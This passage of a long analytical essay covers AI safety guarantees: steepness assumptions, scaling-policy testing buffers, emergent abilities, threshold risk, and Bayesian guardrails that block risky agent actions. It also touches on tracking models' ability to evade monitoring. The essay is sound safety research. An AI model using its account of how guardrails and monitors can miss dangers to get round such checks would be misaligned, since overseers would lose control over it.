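The results are impressive, but they depend on knowing L. Fiedler and colleagues calculated it from the test function itself, on a fine grid, and added 10 percent. On a real machine, that function is unknown. They also reject estimating L from trials, because the trials would already have to be safe. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, suggest taking L from physical knowledge or detailed simulations, and leave practitioners to judge whether the assumption holds in each case. This advice is reasonable for a motor, where the physics of heat is well understood, but much less useful for a system that nobody can yet simulate or explain.

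Other researchers doubted that L is easier to know than the RKHS norm. Tokmak, Schön and Baumann (2024), in *PACSBO*, called estimating L "a delicate problem in itself". Tokmak, Krishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces*, consider the two about equally hard to estimate and propose estimating the norm from data instead. Their algorithm generates 1,000 random functions that fit the scores measured so far, calculates the norm of each and adopts a value near the top of the range. In a trial on 200 functions, the estimate was below the true norm twice, well within the promised error rate. The algorithm also tuned the balance of a real pendulum over 30 iterations without an unsafe experiment.

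The estimate is sound if the real function's norm behaves like one more draw from the distribution of the random functions' norms. Tokmak and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has access to "nature's probability space", so the method replaces a guess about the norm with a guess about what kind of function the real one is. The new guess may well be better, since it improves as scores come in. But random functions that all pass smoothly through the known points will not reveal a cliff between two of those points.

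The same paper illustrates where functions tend to be steep with a system in which each time step multiplies any deviation from balance by a number a. With a = 0.9999, a deviation shrinks to less than a ten-thousandth of its size over 100,000 steps. Raising a by 0.0002, to 1.0001, makes it grow about 22,000-fold instead. Tokmak and colleagues conclude that functions are roughest in unsafe regions, and that an algorithm which stays near its tested settings can use a smaller, local norm and explore more boldly. This is reasonable as long as the algorithm stays in the smooth region, but near the edge, scores measured inside that region are a poor guide to how steep the function becomes beyond it.

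### Safe behaviour can be the steeper kind

A steepness estimate can also be too low because it comes from the wrong behaviour. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (Slutzky, Slor and colleagues, May 2026) compared how sharply two kinds of controller must change when their task changes.

Their theory concerns a simple linear system. At each step a matrix A carries the state forward, the controller's action enters through a matrix B, and disturbances push the state around. The task is a matrix Q, which sets the penalty for each kind of deviation, and a further matrix R penalizes strong actions. An ordinary controller minimizes the expected penalty. A safe controller minimizes the worst penalty that disturbances of a limited total size can cause. Control theory supplies a rule for calculating either controller from Q, so each rule has a steepness bound of its own. Under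 several technical conditions, Theorem 1 states that

L(safe) ≥ α³ / ( ‖A‖ · (2 + 4 ‖B‖² ‖R⁻¹‖) ) · L(ordinary).

The bars denote the size of a matrix, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that equals 1 for a system with a single state variable. If B and R are also 1 in such a system, the factor is 1/(6A). When A = 0.01, meaning that deviations shrink on their own to 1 percent of their size at each step, the safe controller is at least 17 times as steep as the ordinary one. The factor falls to 1.7 at A = 0.1 and to 0.83 at A = 0.2, where the theorem no longer establishes that the safe controller is steeper. However, in simulations of systems with four state variables, Slutzky and colleagues estimated that the safe controller was steeper in every case, even where the theorem's conditions failed.

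They also trained agents to imitate either a safe teacher or one that ignored safety, and tested them on new tasks. One experiment used the linear system, one a simulated quadcopter flying to a target, and one a small language model that handles customer records in a simulated web browser. They measured error as the distance between the agent's output and the teacher's.

| Setting | Error on new tasks, safe teacher | Error on new tasks, unsafe teacher |
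|---|---|---|
| Linear system, perfect imitation in training | 1,265.5 | 14.2 |
| Linear system, limited training data | 4,018.1 | 33.8 |
| Quadcopter, avoiding forbidden zones | 144.7 | 24.8 |
| Quadcopter, coping with disturbances | 194.2 | 24.8 |
| Language model, customer records | 25.9 | 16.9 |

The gaps were far smaller on the training tasks, where the language model's errors were 16.5 with the safe teacher and 15.8 with the other. Good results in training therefore did not reveal the difference on new tasks.

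The evidence is weaker for the systems lower in the table. Slutzky and colleagues estimated steepness only for the linear system, and inferred it from the errors for the quadcopter and the language model. The gap for the language model is real but modest, and at about a billion parameters the model was tiny by current standards. The errors also don't measure accidents. Two very different steering commands may be equally safe, and local generalization concerns an action's safety, not its resemblance to the mentor's. The study therefore doesn't show that risk itself is steep, but it does give a reason not to base L on how smoothly ordinary competence generalizes. A developer who sees an agent's skill carry over smoothly from one task to the next, and assumes that its caution will carry over as far, may be making the same mistake as the engineer with the motor.

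### Testing schedules as an informal version of the rule

AI companies have to choose a step size whenever they train a stronger model. They test the current model for dangerous abilities, estimate how far it is from a threshold, and decide how much more development to allow before testing again. The distance to the threshold corresponds to m, the ability's growth rate to L, and the interval between tests to the step.

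Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, wrote a rule of this kind into the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Its tests were meant to give a warning while a model still needed six times more effective compute to reach the dangerous ability. Effective compute combines the number of operations used in training with gains in efficiency, so a method that does the same job with half the operations counts as a doubling.

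A sixfold buffer is m/L expressed as a distance along the compute axis. A fourfold step fits within it, leaving a factor of 1.5. But locating the point six times short of the threshold requires knowing how fast the ability grows with compute, which proved difficult. In the public log of its policy, Anthropic (2026) admits that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the buffer, and that its techniques could not give "confident buffer predictions". It had relied on observation and rough predictions instead. It considered the risk minimal for the time being because capabilities were improving "more smoothly with scale".

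That is a smoothness assumption, and the sixfold buffer depends heavily on it. Suppose an ability grows five times as fast with each doubling of effective compute as the company believes. The supposed sixfold buffer would then be only the fifth root of six, or about 1.4-fold, and the model would cross the threshold early in a fourfold step.

Anthropic dropped the fixed buffer from the October 2024 version of the policy, saying that the science could not yet support a precise one. The new version called for new tests after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of other improvements. The earlier limit was three months, which Anthropic had overrun by three days to get better tests, and it lengthened the interval so that staff would not have to rush. The change has some merit, because a hurried test can miss an ability and so overstate the margin. But a longer interval also means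 a longer step, and without a buffer the policy no longer tied the length of the step to the size of the margin.

In February 2026 Anthropic completely rewrote the policy. Version 3.0 introduced Risk Reports, which quantify the risk from all its deployed models, and Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out detailed safety goals. Version 3.3, in force from 26 May 2026, also refined how Anthropic updates its assessment of individual models between reports. A good estimate of present risk helps with m but leaves L open. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August seems less reassuring about L than the 2024 entry in the log. It lists, as one limitation of its argument about misaligned models, that relevant capabilities and propensities "might change suddenly with scale".

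Even m, the margin to a threshold, is hard to estimate. METR, an evaluation organization with extensive access to Anthropic's non-public data, agrees in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low. But it considers it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research. If well-informed people cannot agree on whether the margin is still above zero, dividing it by L will not produce a trustworthy step.

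Anthropic may soon limit the step more directly. In a roadmap of 19 October 2026, it suggested that policies against deploying dangerous models might also need to address the speed of development, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

### Which axis to measure the step on

A stepping rule needs an axis on which neighbouring models are about equally dangerous. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed one based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Companies would adopt common limits, and each would commit not to cross one until it had reached a set milestone in its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour.

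Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool but objects that it leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, which teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems, among other things. The Japanese news site oaoage gives some of his figures in *Anthropic の研究* (2026). Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on a capability index. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both had a loss of about 0.904 but scored 127 and 142.5.

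An estimate of L from such data could be badly wrong. Between GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, the loss fell by about 0.028 and the index rose by 10 points. Between GPT-4o and o3, the loss fell by about 0.002 and the index rose by 22 points, which is roughly 30 times as steep per unit of loss. Where two models have the same loss but different abilities, no value of L is large enough, just as no function of voltage could describe the heated tube that was sometimes quiet and sometimes roaring at 2.16 volts. Oaoage also reports two objections about incentives. Companies could shift their loss figures by changing the training mix or the evaluation format, and a cap on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which might be more dangerous.

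The raw number of operations has a similar weakness, since a company can evidently make its models much more capable without using many more operations. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth of capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He still regards compute as "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

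Effective compute should correct for this if someone can measure the gains in efficiency. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the published methods and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At a fixed budget of 10¹⁹ operations, better data raised effective compute by a factor of 12.0 and better model designs raised it by a factor of 3.7. If the two factors multiply, the total gain is a factor of 44, or between two and three fourfold steps with no extra operations. The models were small and the benchmarks fairly easy, so the factors for frontier models may be quite different.

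The measured and actual sizes of a step may differ systematically. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many innovations help little in small training runs and a great deal in large ones. In his example, which uses invented numbers, a design improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 at 10²⁰ operations and by a factor of 4 at 10²⁵. A company that measured the gain in a small trial would record a step of 10 percent, then take a fourfold step in the large run.

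A model can also become more capable after its training ends. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, describes models that keep improving as they use more computation on a task, even beyond the most they used on any task in training. He expects this to make testing for dangerous abilities much harder. A user with more computation than the testers had can run the same model at a level nobody has tested.

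The six-month interval, the other half of the 2024 rule, also covers more progress than it used to. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90 percent acceleration in its capability index to April 2024. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that in November 2026 an independent monitoring group found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. At double the pace, six months bring as much progress as a year did before, so a company that wanted to keep its steps the same size would have to halve the interval.

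Measured capability is a more natural axis because it is closer to the harm. But a general index averages over many skills, and a single dangerous skill may jump while the average hardly moves. Kaplan therefore wants companies to track several things together, including overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of compute. Using several axes can separate models that look identical on one, but it also enlarges the space to be tested, just as extra features increased the mentor's workload. A company tests only a limited number of models a year, and the more axes it uses, the farther each new model is likely to be from any it has already tested.

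## Whether a jump in harm is also a jump in risk

Harm may jump at a threshold while the probability of harm rises gradually. The guarantees that need a finite steepness bound concern the probability, so they may still hold even though a step from safe to fatal has no such bound.

### How uncertainty smooths a threshold

The argument runs as follows.

1. Harm jumps at a threshold. Every setting below it is safe and every setting above it is catastrophic.
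2. The guarantees limit the chance of catastrophe, as in the model by Plaut and colleagues.
3. Nobody knows exactly where the threshold lies. An observer can only spread probability over its possible positions, with a density f that is higher where the threshold is more likely to be.
4. The chance F(x) that a setting x is past the threshold is the area under f up to x. Moving from x to y adds or removes a strip of area as wide as the distance moved and no taller than the peak of f.

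Therefore

|F(x) − F(y)| ≤ max f · |x − y|,

which is a Lipschitz condition with L = max f.

For a normal distribution, the height of the peak, and therefore L, is about 0.4 divided by the standard deviation. If the standard deviation is 1, L is about 0.4, and moving the setting by 0.01 adds at most 0.4 percentage points to the risk. If the standard deviation is 0.1, L is about 4, and the same move can add up to 4 percentage points.

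L therefore rises as the observer learns more about the threshold, and no finite L exists once the observer knows it exactly. A small L can result from ignorance of the threshold, and the better-informed observer is safer despite having a larger L. For example, if a setting is half a unit below the expected threshold, the chance that it is already past the actual threshold is about 3 in 10 million when the observer's uncertainty has a standard deviation of 0.1, but 31 percent when the standard deviation is 1.

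Economists smooth thresholds in the same way. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié (2026) study a planner who controls a stock, such as atmospheric carbon dioxide, that triggers a catastrophe if it passes an unknown threshold. If the catastrophe follows at once, the expected loss rises smoothly as the stock grows. But they warn against treating an unknown threshold as an ordinary risk that depends on the stock's current level.

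Two machines that each run at a constant setting can have the same 2 percent risk of exploding on the first day but very different chances of lasting 100 days. If a machine has a 2 percent chance of exploding every day, it has a 13 percent chance of lasting 100 days. If there is instead a 2 percent chance that its setting is past a fixed threshold, and crossing the threshold causes an immediate explosion, it has a 98 percent chance of lasting 100 days, because a machine that survives the first day must be below the threshold and will keep running.

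### Risk in the world and risk in the observer's beliefs

The third premise is about the observer, but the threshold itself has a definite position. If it is at 8.3, the risk is 0 at 8.2 and 1 at 8.4, whatever anyone believes. Plaut and colleagues prove their regret bound for every actual payoff function that satisfies local generalization. A step satisfies it only if the mentor keeps a safety margin, as in the cliff example. Showing that the observer's average over many possible worlds is smooth therefore does not show that the theorem applies to the actual world.

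The average can even be flat while disaster is nearly certain. In the proof of Theorem E.3, one of a million sections calls for a different action, and every section is equally likely to be that one. The usual action therefore has an average payoff of 0.999999 in every situation. The agent still almost certainly fails, because the special section stays the same for the whole deployment and the agent keeps encountering it.

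The defence also relies on Bayesian inference, which Plaut and colleagues had avoided. Bayesian inference starts from a probability distribution over possible worlds, called a prior, and updates it as evidence comes in. The prior has to include the true world or an approximation to it. The smooth curve F is a prior, and it may be wrong. An observer who expects the threshold at 5, with a standard deviation of 1, gives a setting of 2 a 99.9 percent chance of being safe, even if the threshold is actually at 1.

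Expected risk is still useful. People have to act on their beliefs, and if an observer's beliefs are well calibrated, about 4 in 1,000 moves with a believed risk of 0.4 percent will end badly, which is a good reason to prefer small risks to large ones. But calibration gives a weaker assurance than a theorem about the world the system is actually running in.

Sometimes the smoothness is a real feature of the world. Two patients with spots of the same size on their X-rays may differ in other ways, so F(x) can stand for the share of patients in whom a spot of size x is dangerous. A hospital that treats thousands of such patients will see roughly that share. The defence works well here because each patient has a separate threshold.

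It works much less well when many systems share one threshold. Suppose an operator turns up 1,000 machines, and each has a 0.1 percent chance of failing as a result. The expected loss is one machine whether or not the thresholds are related. If the thresholds are independent, there is a 63 percent chance of losing at least one machine and almost no chance of losing more than ten. If all the machines have the same threshold, there is a 99.9 percent chance of losing none and a 0.1 percent chance of losing all 1,000. Copies of a single AI model are probably closer to the second case, because they have the same internal parameters and may well fail under the same conditions.

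### The risk of the next step

F(x) is the risk judged before anyone has moved. Someone who has already reached x without a catastrophe needs to know the risk of the next step given survival so far. Lemoine and Traeger (2012), in *Tipping Points and Ambiguity in the Economics of Climate Change*, calculate this for a threshold that is equally likely to lie anywhere up to a bound B. The risk of moving from x to a higher setting x′, no higher than B, is

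(x′ − x) / (B − x).

With B = 10, the risk is 1/5 when moving from 5 to 6 and 1/2 when moving from 8 to 9. The density is 0.1 throughout, so F is equally steep at both points. The risk rises because surviving to 8 rules out every threshold below 8, so all the probability now lies between 8 and 10.

For very small steps, the risk per unit of distance is f(x) / (1 − F(x)), called the hazard rate. This is the relevant slope for Plaut and colleagues' model because their payoffs are probabilities given that no catastrophe has happened yet. In the example, the hazard rate equals 1 / (10 − x), which is 0.5 at x = 8 and 10 at x = 9.9, and grows without limit as x approaches 10. So even the observer's own risk, which was supposed to be smooth, violates the Lipschitz condition near x = 10.

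Whether the hazard rate rises, and how fast, depends on the shape of the prior. The table compares three priors, each giving even odds that the threshold lies above 5.

| Prior for the threshold | Risk from 0 to 1 | Risk from 5 to 6, having survived to 5 | Risk from 8 to 9, having survived to 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely anywhere from 0 to 10 | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| Exponential: the chance of lying above x halves every 5 units | 13% | 13% | 13% |
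| Long-tailed: the chance of lying above x is 5/(5 + x) | 17% | 9% | 7% |

All three priors give a smooth F, with an L of at most 0.2, but the risk they imply for the step from 8 to 9 ranges from 7 to 50 percent. Reaching 8 safely is weak evidence for one prior over another, since it is only about twice as likely under the long-tailed prior as under the uniform one.

Lemoine and Traeger's figures have the same sensitivity. Their main climate model puts the upper bound at 4.27 °C of warming since 1900, and they also try bounds from 3 to 9 °C. If the world has warmed by 2.5 °C without tipping, by their formula the same further 0.1 °C carries a risk of about 6 percent with the main bound, 20 percent with the lowest and 1.5 percent with the highest.

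Breaking a move into smaller steps doesn't reduce the risk. Going from 5 to 6 in ten steps of 0.1 gives a survival chance of 49/50 × 48/49 × … × 40/41. Everything cancels except 40/50, so the risk is 20 percent, the same as for a single step. Small steps protected the engineer with the motor because the thermometer gave a useful reading after each one. When a threshold gives no sign of its approach, all we can observe before the catastrophe is that nothing has happened yet. Even that may mislead us if harm is delayed, because a catastrophe may already be under way, as Liski and Salanié stress.

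### The dispute over emergent abilities

Whether a change looks smooth also depends on what people measure, a point that led to a well-known dispute in AI. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, and concluded that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

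Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that the jumps came mainly from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each token (a small unit of text, such as a digit) right with probability p, independently of the others. If an answer counts only when all ten of its tokens are right, the model succeeds with probability p¹⁰. As p rises from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.99, the success rate rises from 0.1 percent to 3, 35 and 90 percent. Someone who sees only the success rate might think the ability appeared suddenly.

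They tested this on arithmetic problems with OpenAI's GPT-3 family. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens were wrong, performance improved smoothly with model size. Even under all-or-nothing scoring, a larger test showed that the small models did better than chance. A model that is right once in 1,000 tries has a 90 percent chance of scoring zero on a 100-question test.

Schaeffer and colleagues' survey of BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, supported the same conclusion. Over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring methods. One gives credit only for an exact match with the right answer, and the other only if the model assigns the right option the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps under the second method disappeared when the researchers scored the probabilities directly.

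Of the two scoring methods, only the curve p¹⁰ has a finite L, which matters for safety guarantees. The curve is steep, but its slope never exceeds 10. A multiple-choice score is a step function, which with two options jumps from 0 to 1 when the probability of the right one passes one half. Averaging over many questions smooths the overall score, as averaging over patients does, but the score on each question still jumps.

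The reply convinced many people that some jumps were artefacts, but *Quanta Magazine* reported in 2024 that other scientists thought it had not fully dispelled the idea of emergence. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer, the standard design for language models, cannot solve without a minimum number of layers. This is strong evidence that some abilities have real thresholds. It also exposes a weakness in the Lipschitz condition. Layers come in whole numbers, so two models of different depth are at least one layer apart. A success rate can't change by more than 1, so it always satisfies the condition with L = 1. A developer therefore learns nothing from the condition about the effect of adding a layer.

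According to *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the field, some discontinuities remain under continuous scoring. In these cases, training runs that differ only in their random starting point produce two separate clusters of results. The average over many runs can rise gradually with model size even though each run ends up in one cluster or the other. A developer who trains and releases one model gets only one of these results, so a smooth average gives limited assurance about that model.

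An all-or-nothing score is sometimes a better measure of harm than a smoother one. Suppose a cyberattack needs ten successful steps in a row. Raising the success rate per step from 90 to 95 percent raises the chance of a complete attack from 35 to 60 percent. The harm comes from the complete attack, so all-or-nothing scoring is the right measure of danger here. The success rate per step is still useful for forecasting, because a tester can extrapolate it and then calculate the chance of a complete attack, but that chance will still rise steeply.

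### Capability without a natural scale

Stretching some parts of the horizontal axis more than others can also change whether a finite L exists. If risk equals the square root of a dose, its slope grows without limit near zero, so no finite L works. Plotted against the square root of the dose, the same risk is a straight line with L = 1. A change of unit has no such effect, because measuring the dial in tenths of a unit makes every distance ten times larger and L ten times smaller, so their product stays the same.

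A dose can be measured in milligrams, but Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that AI capability has no such unit. A scale on which each additional point meant the same amount of improvement would let people say how fast capability is growing, but Lewis argues that existing measures are reliable for little more than ranking models. For example, if one student scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test and another scores 4, the first is probably better at mathematics, but not necessarily 50 percent better.

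One of his examples is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, with length measured by how long the task takes people. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 293 minutes, and its successor, Opus 4.6, had one of 719. Opus 4.6 is better whether the horizon is measured in minutes or in doublings, but the relative size of the improvement depends on which is used. The improvement was larger than all earlier progress in AI combined when measured in minutes, but it was only 1.3 doublings, compared with 8.2 for the progress from one minute to 293.

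Lewis also questions the 2024 acceleration in Epoch AI's capability index. In his analysis, benchmarks released since then separate models of similar ability about 1.5 times as sharply, on average, as older benchmarks do. They also concentrate on reasoning, where newer models are particularly strong. Steady improvement could therefore look like acceleration. METR's measure may contain a similar artefact where its short tasks give way to longer ones, so its agreement with Epoch's index is weaker evidence of acceleration than it seems. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, and the acceleration may well be real, but it is too uncertain to be a reliable basis for calculating a step size.

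If only the ranking of models is meaningful, the claim that risk is smooth in capability has almost no content. Any continuous, steadily rising risk becomes a straight line if we define capability as the risk itself. Even a sudden jump disappears if we leave a gap in the capability scale where the jump occurs, much as an extra feature could separate safe situations from dangerous ones. Lewis is slightly less pessimistic, since he thinks people can often tell a large gap from a small one, but such rough comparisons are not enough to determine a value for L.

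There is much less freedom to rescale when measuring harm, because probability already has a natural scale. Increasing the risk of catastrophe from 1 to 10 percent adds ten times as many expected catastrophes as increasing it from 0.1 to 1 percent, although the two increases look the same size on a logarithmic chart. A forecaster may use the logarithm, but has to convert the result back to a probability before deciding whether an increase is acceptable.

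A scale for the horizontal axis is useful if a developer can read it before taking the step. Examples are the number of operations in a training run, the number of copies in use and the number of accounts an agent can access. A developer can choose any of these, provided the step and L are on the same scale. A scale that nobody can read until the harm has occurred offers no protection, even if it makes the curve smooth. Lewis advises arguing about specific questions with concrete indicators. For cybersecurity, he suggests indicators such as incidents, insurance premiums and known software vulnerabilities. *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem* similarly recommends following individual milestones instead of combining them into one number.

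### From crossing a threshold to the size of the loss

So far, we have assumed that crossing the threshold always causes the same amount of harm. In *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, Perrier (2025) tries to connect the chance of crossing with the distribution of losses. He argues that under certain conditions, a threshold produces heavy-tailed losses, meaning that rare, extreme events account for much of the total.

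In his model the threshold is fixed, and a control parameter α fluctuates at random. If α varies normally around the operator's chosen setting with a standard deviation of 1, the actual chance of crossing the threshold is a smooth function of that setting, with L about 0.4. The loss Y is zero below the threshold and depends on the system's new state above it.

Theorem 1 in the paper states that

Pr(Y > y) = Pr(α ≥ threshold + η(y)),

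where the offset η(y) shrinks to zero as the loss y grows. If so, limiting the chance of a huge loss would amount to limiting the chance of crossing at all.

Perrier then derives the offset from a fold, the kind of bifurcation that tips the lake. Past the threshold, the new state grows as the excess of α over the threshold raised to a power m, which is 1/2 for a fold. If the loss is the state raised to a power p, the offset is

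η(y) ≈ C · y^(1/(mp)).

With m = 1/2 and p = 2, this is C · y, so a loss of 100 needs an excess 100 times as large as a loss of 1 does. The offset grows without limit, although the theorem requires it to vanish.

The conflict is serious because the two versions lead to very different losses. If the offset vanishes and the chance of crossing is 5 percent, the chance of a loss above any given amount is also about 5 percent or more, which means an infinite loss with a probability of 5 percent. In a heavy-tailed distribution of the kind Perrier wants, the chance of exceeding a given amount would fall towards zero as the amount rises.

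If the offset grows, the shape of the losses' tail comes from the tail of α. Suppose α is normal with a standard deviation of 1, the threshold lies two standard deviations above the mean, and the loss equals the excess of α over the threshold. The chance of any loss is then 2.3 percent, the chance of a loss above 1 is 0.13 percent, and the chance of a loss above 3 is about 3 in 10 million. This tail is very thin. Perrier gets a heavy tail by assuming that α has "a suitable tail", so in this version the heavy tail is largely assumed. The jump also disappears, because the loss starts from zero at the threshold and rises in proportion to the excess.

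Perrier also gives a formula that could preserve the heavy tail, in which the new state is most extreme just past the threshold and milder farther on. Huge losses then occur only when α lands in a narrow band beyond the threshold. The band's width and the probability of landing in it both shrink as a power of the loss, which gives a heavy tail even if α is normally distributed. But the inequality in Theorem 1 would have to change, because α must now lie within the offset instead of beyond it. A slight crossing would also have to do more damage than a large one, which seems unlikely for most harms.

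In every version of the argument, no loss occurs unless α crosses the threshold, so the chance of a loss of any size is at most the chance of crossing. Keeping α well below the threshold is therefore sound advice wherever someone can identify and measure α. Perrier suggests that α could be computing resources, the degree of a system's agency or the intensity of attacks on it, and acknowledges that what α represents is still debated.

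## Guarantees that do not assume smooth risk

Local generalization limits the harm from a mistake. The Bayesian alternative addresses the agent's uncertainty about where the danger lies. The system keeps many theories of the world and refuses an action if the chance of harm is too high under any sufficiently plausible theory. This rule does not require harm to change gradually.

### The most worried member of the committee

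*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes a committee of wise people, each with a theory that fits all the data. One of them is right, but nobody knows who. If the committee averages its members' estimates of harm, it gets the expected risk, but the other estimates may outweigh the correct one. If it acts on the highest estimate instead, the true risk cannot exceed that estimate.

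In practice, some theories are far more plausible than others, so the committee needs a rule that drops absurd theories but keeps the true one. The following proof shows that such a rule exists.

1. Start with a list of theories and give each a prior weight, so that the weights add up to 1. The list may be infinite if its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. The true theory must be on it, with some weight p above zero.
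2. After each observation, multiply every theory's weight by the probability that the theory gave to that observation. Then rescale the weights so that they add up to 1 again.
3. The true theory can lose weight through bad luck, but rarely much. Treat 1 divided by its weight as the price of a share. This price never rises on average, so nobody can expect to profit from holding the share, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory's weight therefore never falls below δ · p.
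4. Rank the theories by weight. Keep a theory if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all the theories above it.
5. If α is smaller than δ · p, the true theory is always among those kept, with probability at least 1 − δ.
6. As long as it is, the true chance of harm from any action is at most the highest chance that any of the kept theories gives.

A guardrail, a program that checks each proposed action, can then block every action whose highest estimate exceeds a chosen limit. If p = 0.01 and the user accepts a 5 percent chance that the guarantee fails, α must be below 0.0005. The user doesn't know p, because nobody knows which theory is true. The smallest prior weight is a safe substitute for p when the list of theories is short, but an infinite list has no smallest weight, so no single α covers every theory.

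The bound holds even if the observations depend on one another and on the system's own actions, as they do whenever an agent learns while it acts. For independent observations from an unchanging source, Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory's weight approaches 1, provided that no two theories on the list make identical predictions. After enough data, the theory with the largest product of weight and harm estimate gives an estimate at least as high as the true risk, but the theorem does not specify how much data is enough. With dependent observations, the true theory's weight may never approach 1. The proof shows only that the weight stays above a floor, but this holds from the first observation onwards.

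### Three theories, one with a step

Suppose a machine has a dial from 0 to 10. Some runs end in a minor fault that is easy to repair. Above 7 the machine is certain to explode, but nobody knows this. The operator considers three theories, called Flat, Slope and Step, and makes 50 runs at settings up to 5. Five end in a minor fault and none in an explosion.

| Theory | Prior weight | Chance of a minor fault | Weight after 50 runs | Chance of explosion at 6 | Chance of explosion at 8 |
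|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 69% | 10% | 92.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Slope | 30% | 20% | 6.4% | 1% | 3% |
| Step | 1% | 10% | 1.3% | 0% | 100% |

Someone proposes turning the dial to 8, and the limit on the chance of harm is 5 percent. The average over the three theories is 1.5 percent, so a guardrail that averages would allow the move. A guardrail with α = 0.0004 keeps all three theories and blocks the move, because the chance of explosion under Step is 100 percent. The same guardrail allows a move to 6, where the highest estimate is 1 percent. The calculation uses no bound on steepness, even though the risk jumps from 0 to 1 at the true threshold.

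Further safe runs below 7 cannot remove Step, because Step and Flat give the same probabilities to everything that happens there, and the ratio of their weights stays at 69 to 1. But if α is carelessly set to 0.05, the guardrail drops Step, the highest remaining estimate at 8 is 3 percent, and the machine explodes.

If Step is left off the list and its weight goes to Flat, then after the same 50 runs Flat has 94 percent of the weight and Slope has 6 percent. The highest estimate at 8 is 3 percent however small α is, so the guardrail allows the move. More safe runs below 7 would only have increased the operator's confidence in Flat.

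A theory that misplaces the step may still help. If it puts the step at 6.5, the guardrail blocks the move to 8, although the theorem no longer applies. If it puts the step at 8.5, the guardrail allows the move.

The obvious remedy is to include a theory for every possible position of the step, but without a smoothness assumption, the guardrail then blocks practically every setting higher than those already tested. Suppose the operator divides Step's 1 percent equally among 1,000 positions. Each theory gets a prior weight of 0.00001, so α has to be below 0.0000005. Safe runs up to 5 don't refute the theory that puts the step just above 5, and with such a small α the guardrail keeps that theory and blocks practically every higher setting. If the machine is in fact safe at every setting, the ban never ends, because only a run above 5 could refute the theory.

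### Caution in an exploding game

Bengio and colleagues tested the bound in a game with ten actions. Each action has ten yes-or-no features, and a hidden list determines which features earn a reward. The agent sees only the reward, with random noise added. If a single reward exceeds a certain level, the game explodes and ends. The researchers chose this rule to imitate situations in which profit conflicts with safety. They ran 10,000 games of up to 25 moves for each guardrail.

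With α close to zero, the guardrail rejected almost every action, so the agent rarely died but earned little. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and the agent died often. In between, it did about as well as a guardrail that averaged over the theories, sometimes with more deaths and less reward. There were 1,024 possible hidden lists, all equally likely at the start, so the theorem offers a useful guarantee only for α below about 0.001, where the guardrail is too cautious to let the agent act freely.

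A second test compared the guardrail's estimates with the true risks. The guardrail overestimated risk, which is the safer error, more often than the theorem requires. But with large α, it usually underestimated the risk of actions that had a 50 percent chance of causing an explosion. Its good overall record came from the less dangerous actions, so testing such a guardrail by its average over all actions would be misleading.

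### Pessimists with a mentor

A guardrail can only refuse, but an agent with a mentor can also hand over control when its own theories disagree. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes such an agent. It keeps its most probable theories until they cover a share β of the total weight, such as 95 percent. It then calculates each possible plan's expected reward under the least favourable of these theories and follows the plan with the highest result. It hands over to the mentor when the mentor seems likely to do clearly better, or when every plan's worst-case expected reward is zero.

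Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened before and that a program can recognize within certain limits on time and memory. The proof pairs the true theory with a copy that is identical until E happens and gives zero reward for ever afterwards. The copy plays the part of Step. Nothing that happens before E can count against it relative to the truth, so with a large enough β the agent keeps it and sees no value in any plan that causes E. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause E, without the mentor choosing the action, is at most

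(1 − β) / (c · w).

Here w is the prior weight of the true theory, and c is the weight of the copy divided by w. If w = 0.01 and c = 0.001, β must be at least 0.9999995 to keep the probability below 5 percent. Cohen and Hutter suggest starting with a period in which the mentor makes every decision, which would raise the weight of the true theory before the agent takes over.

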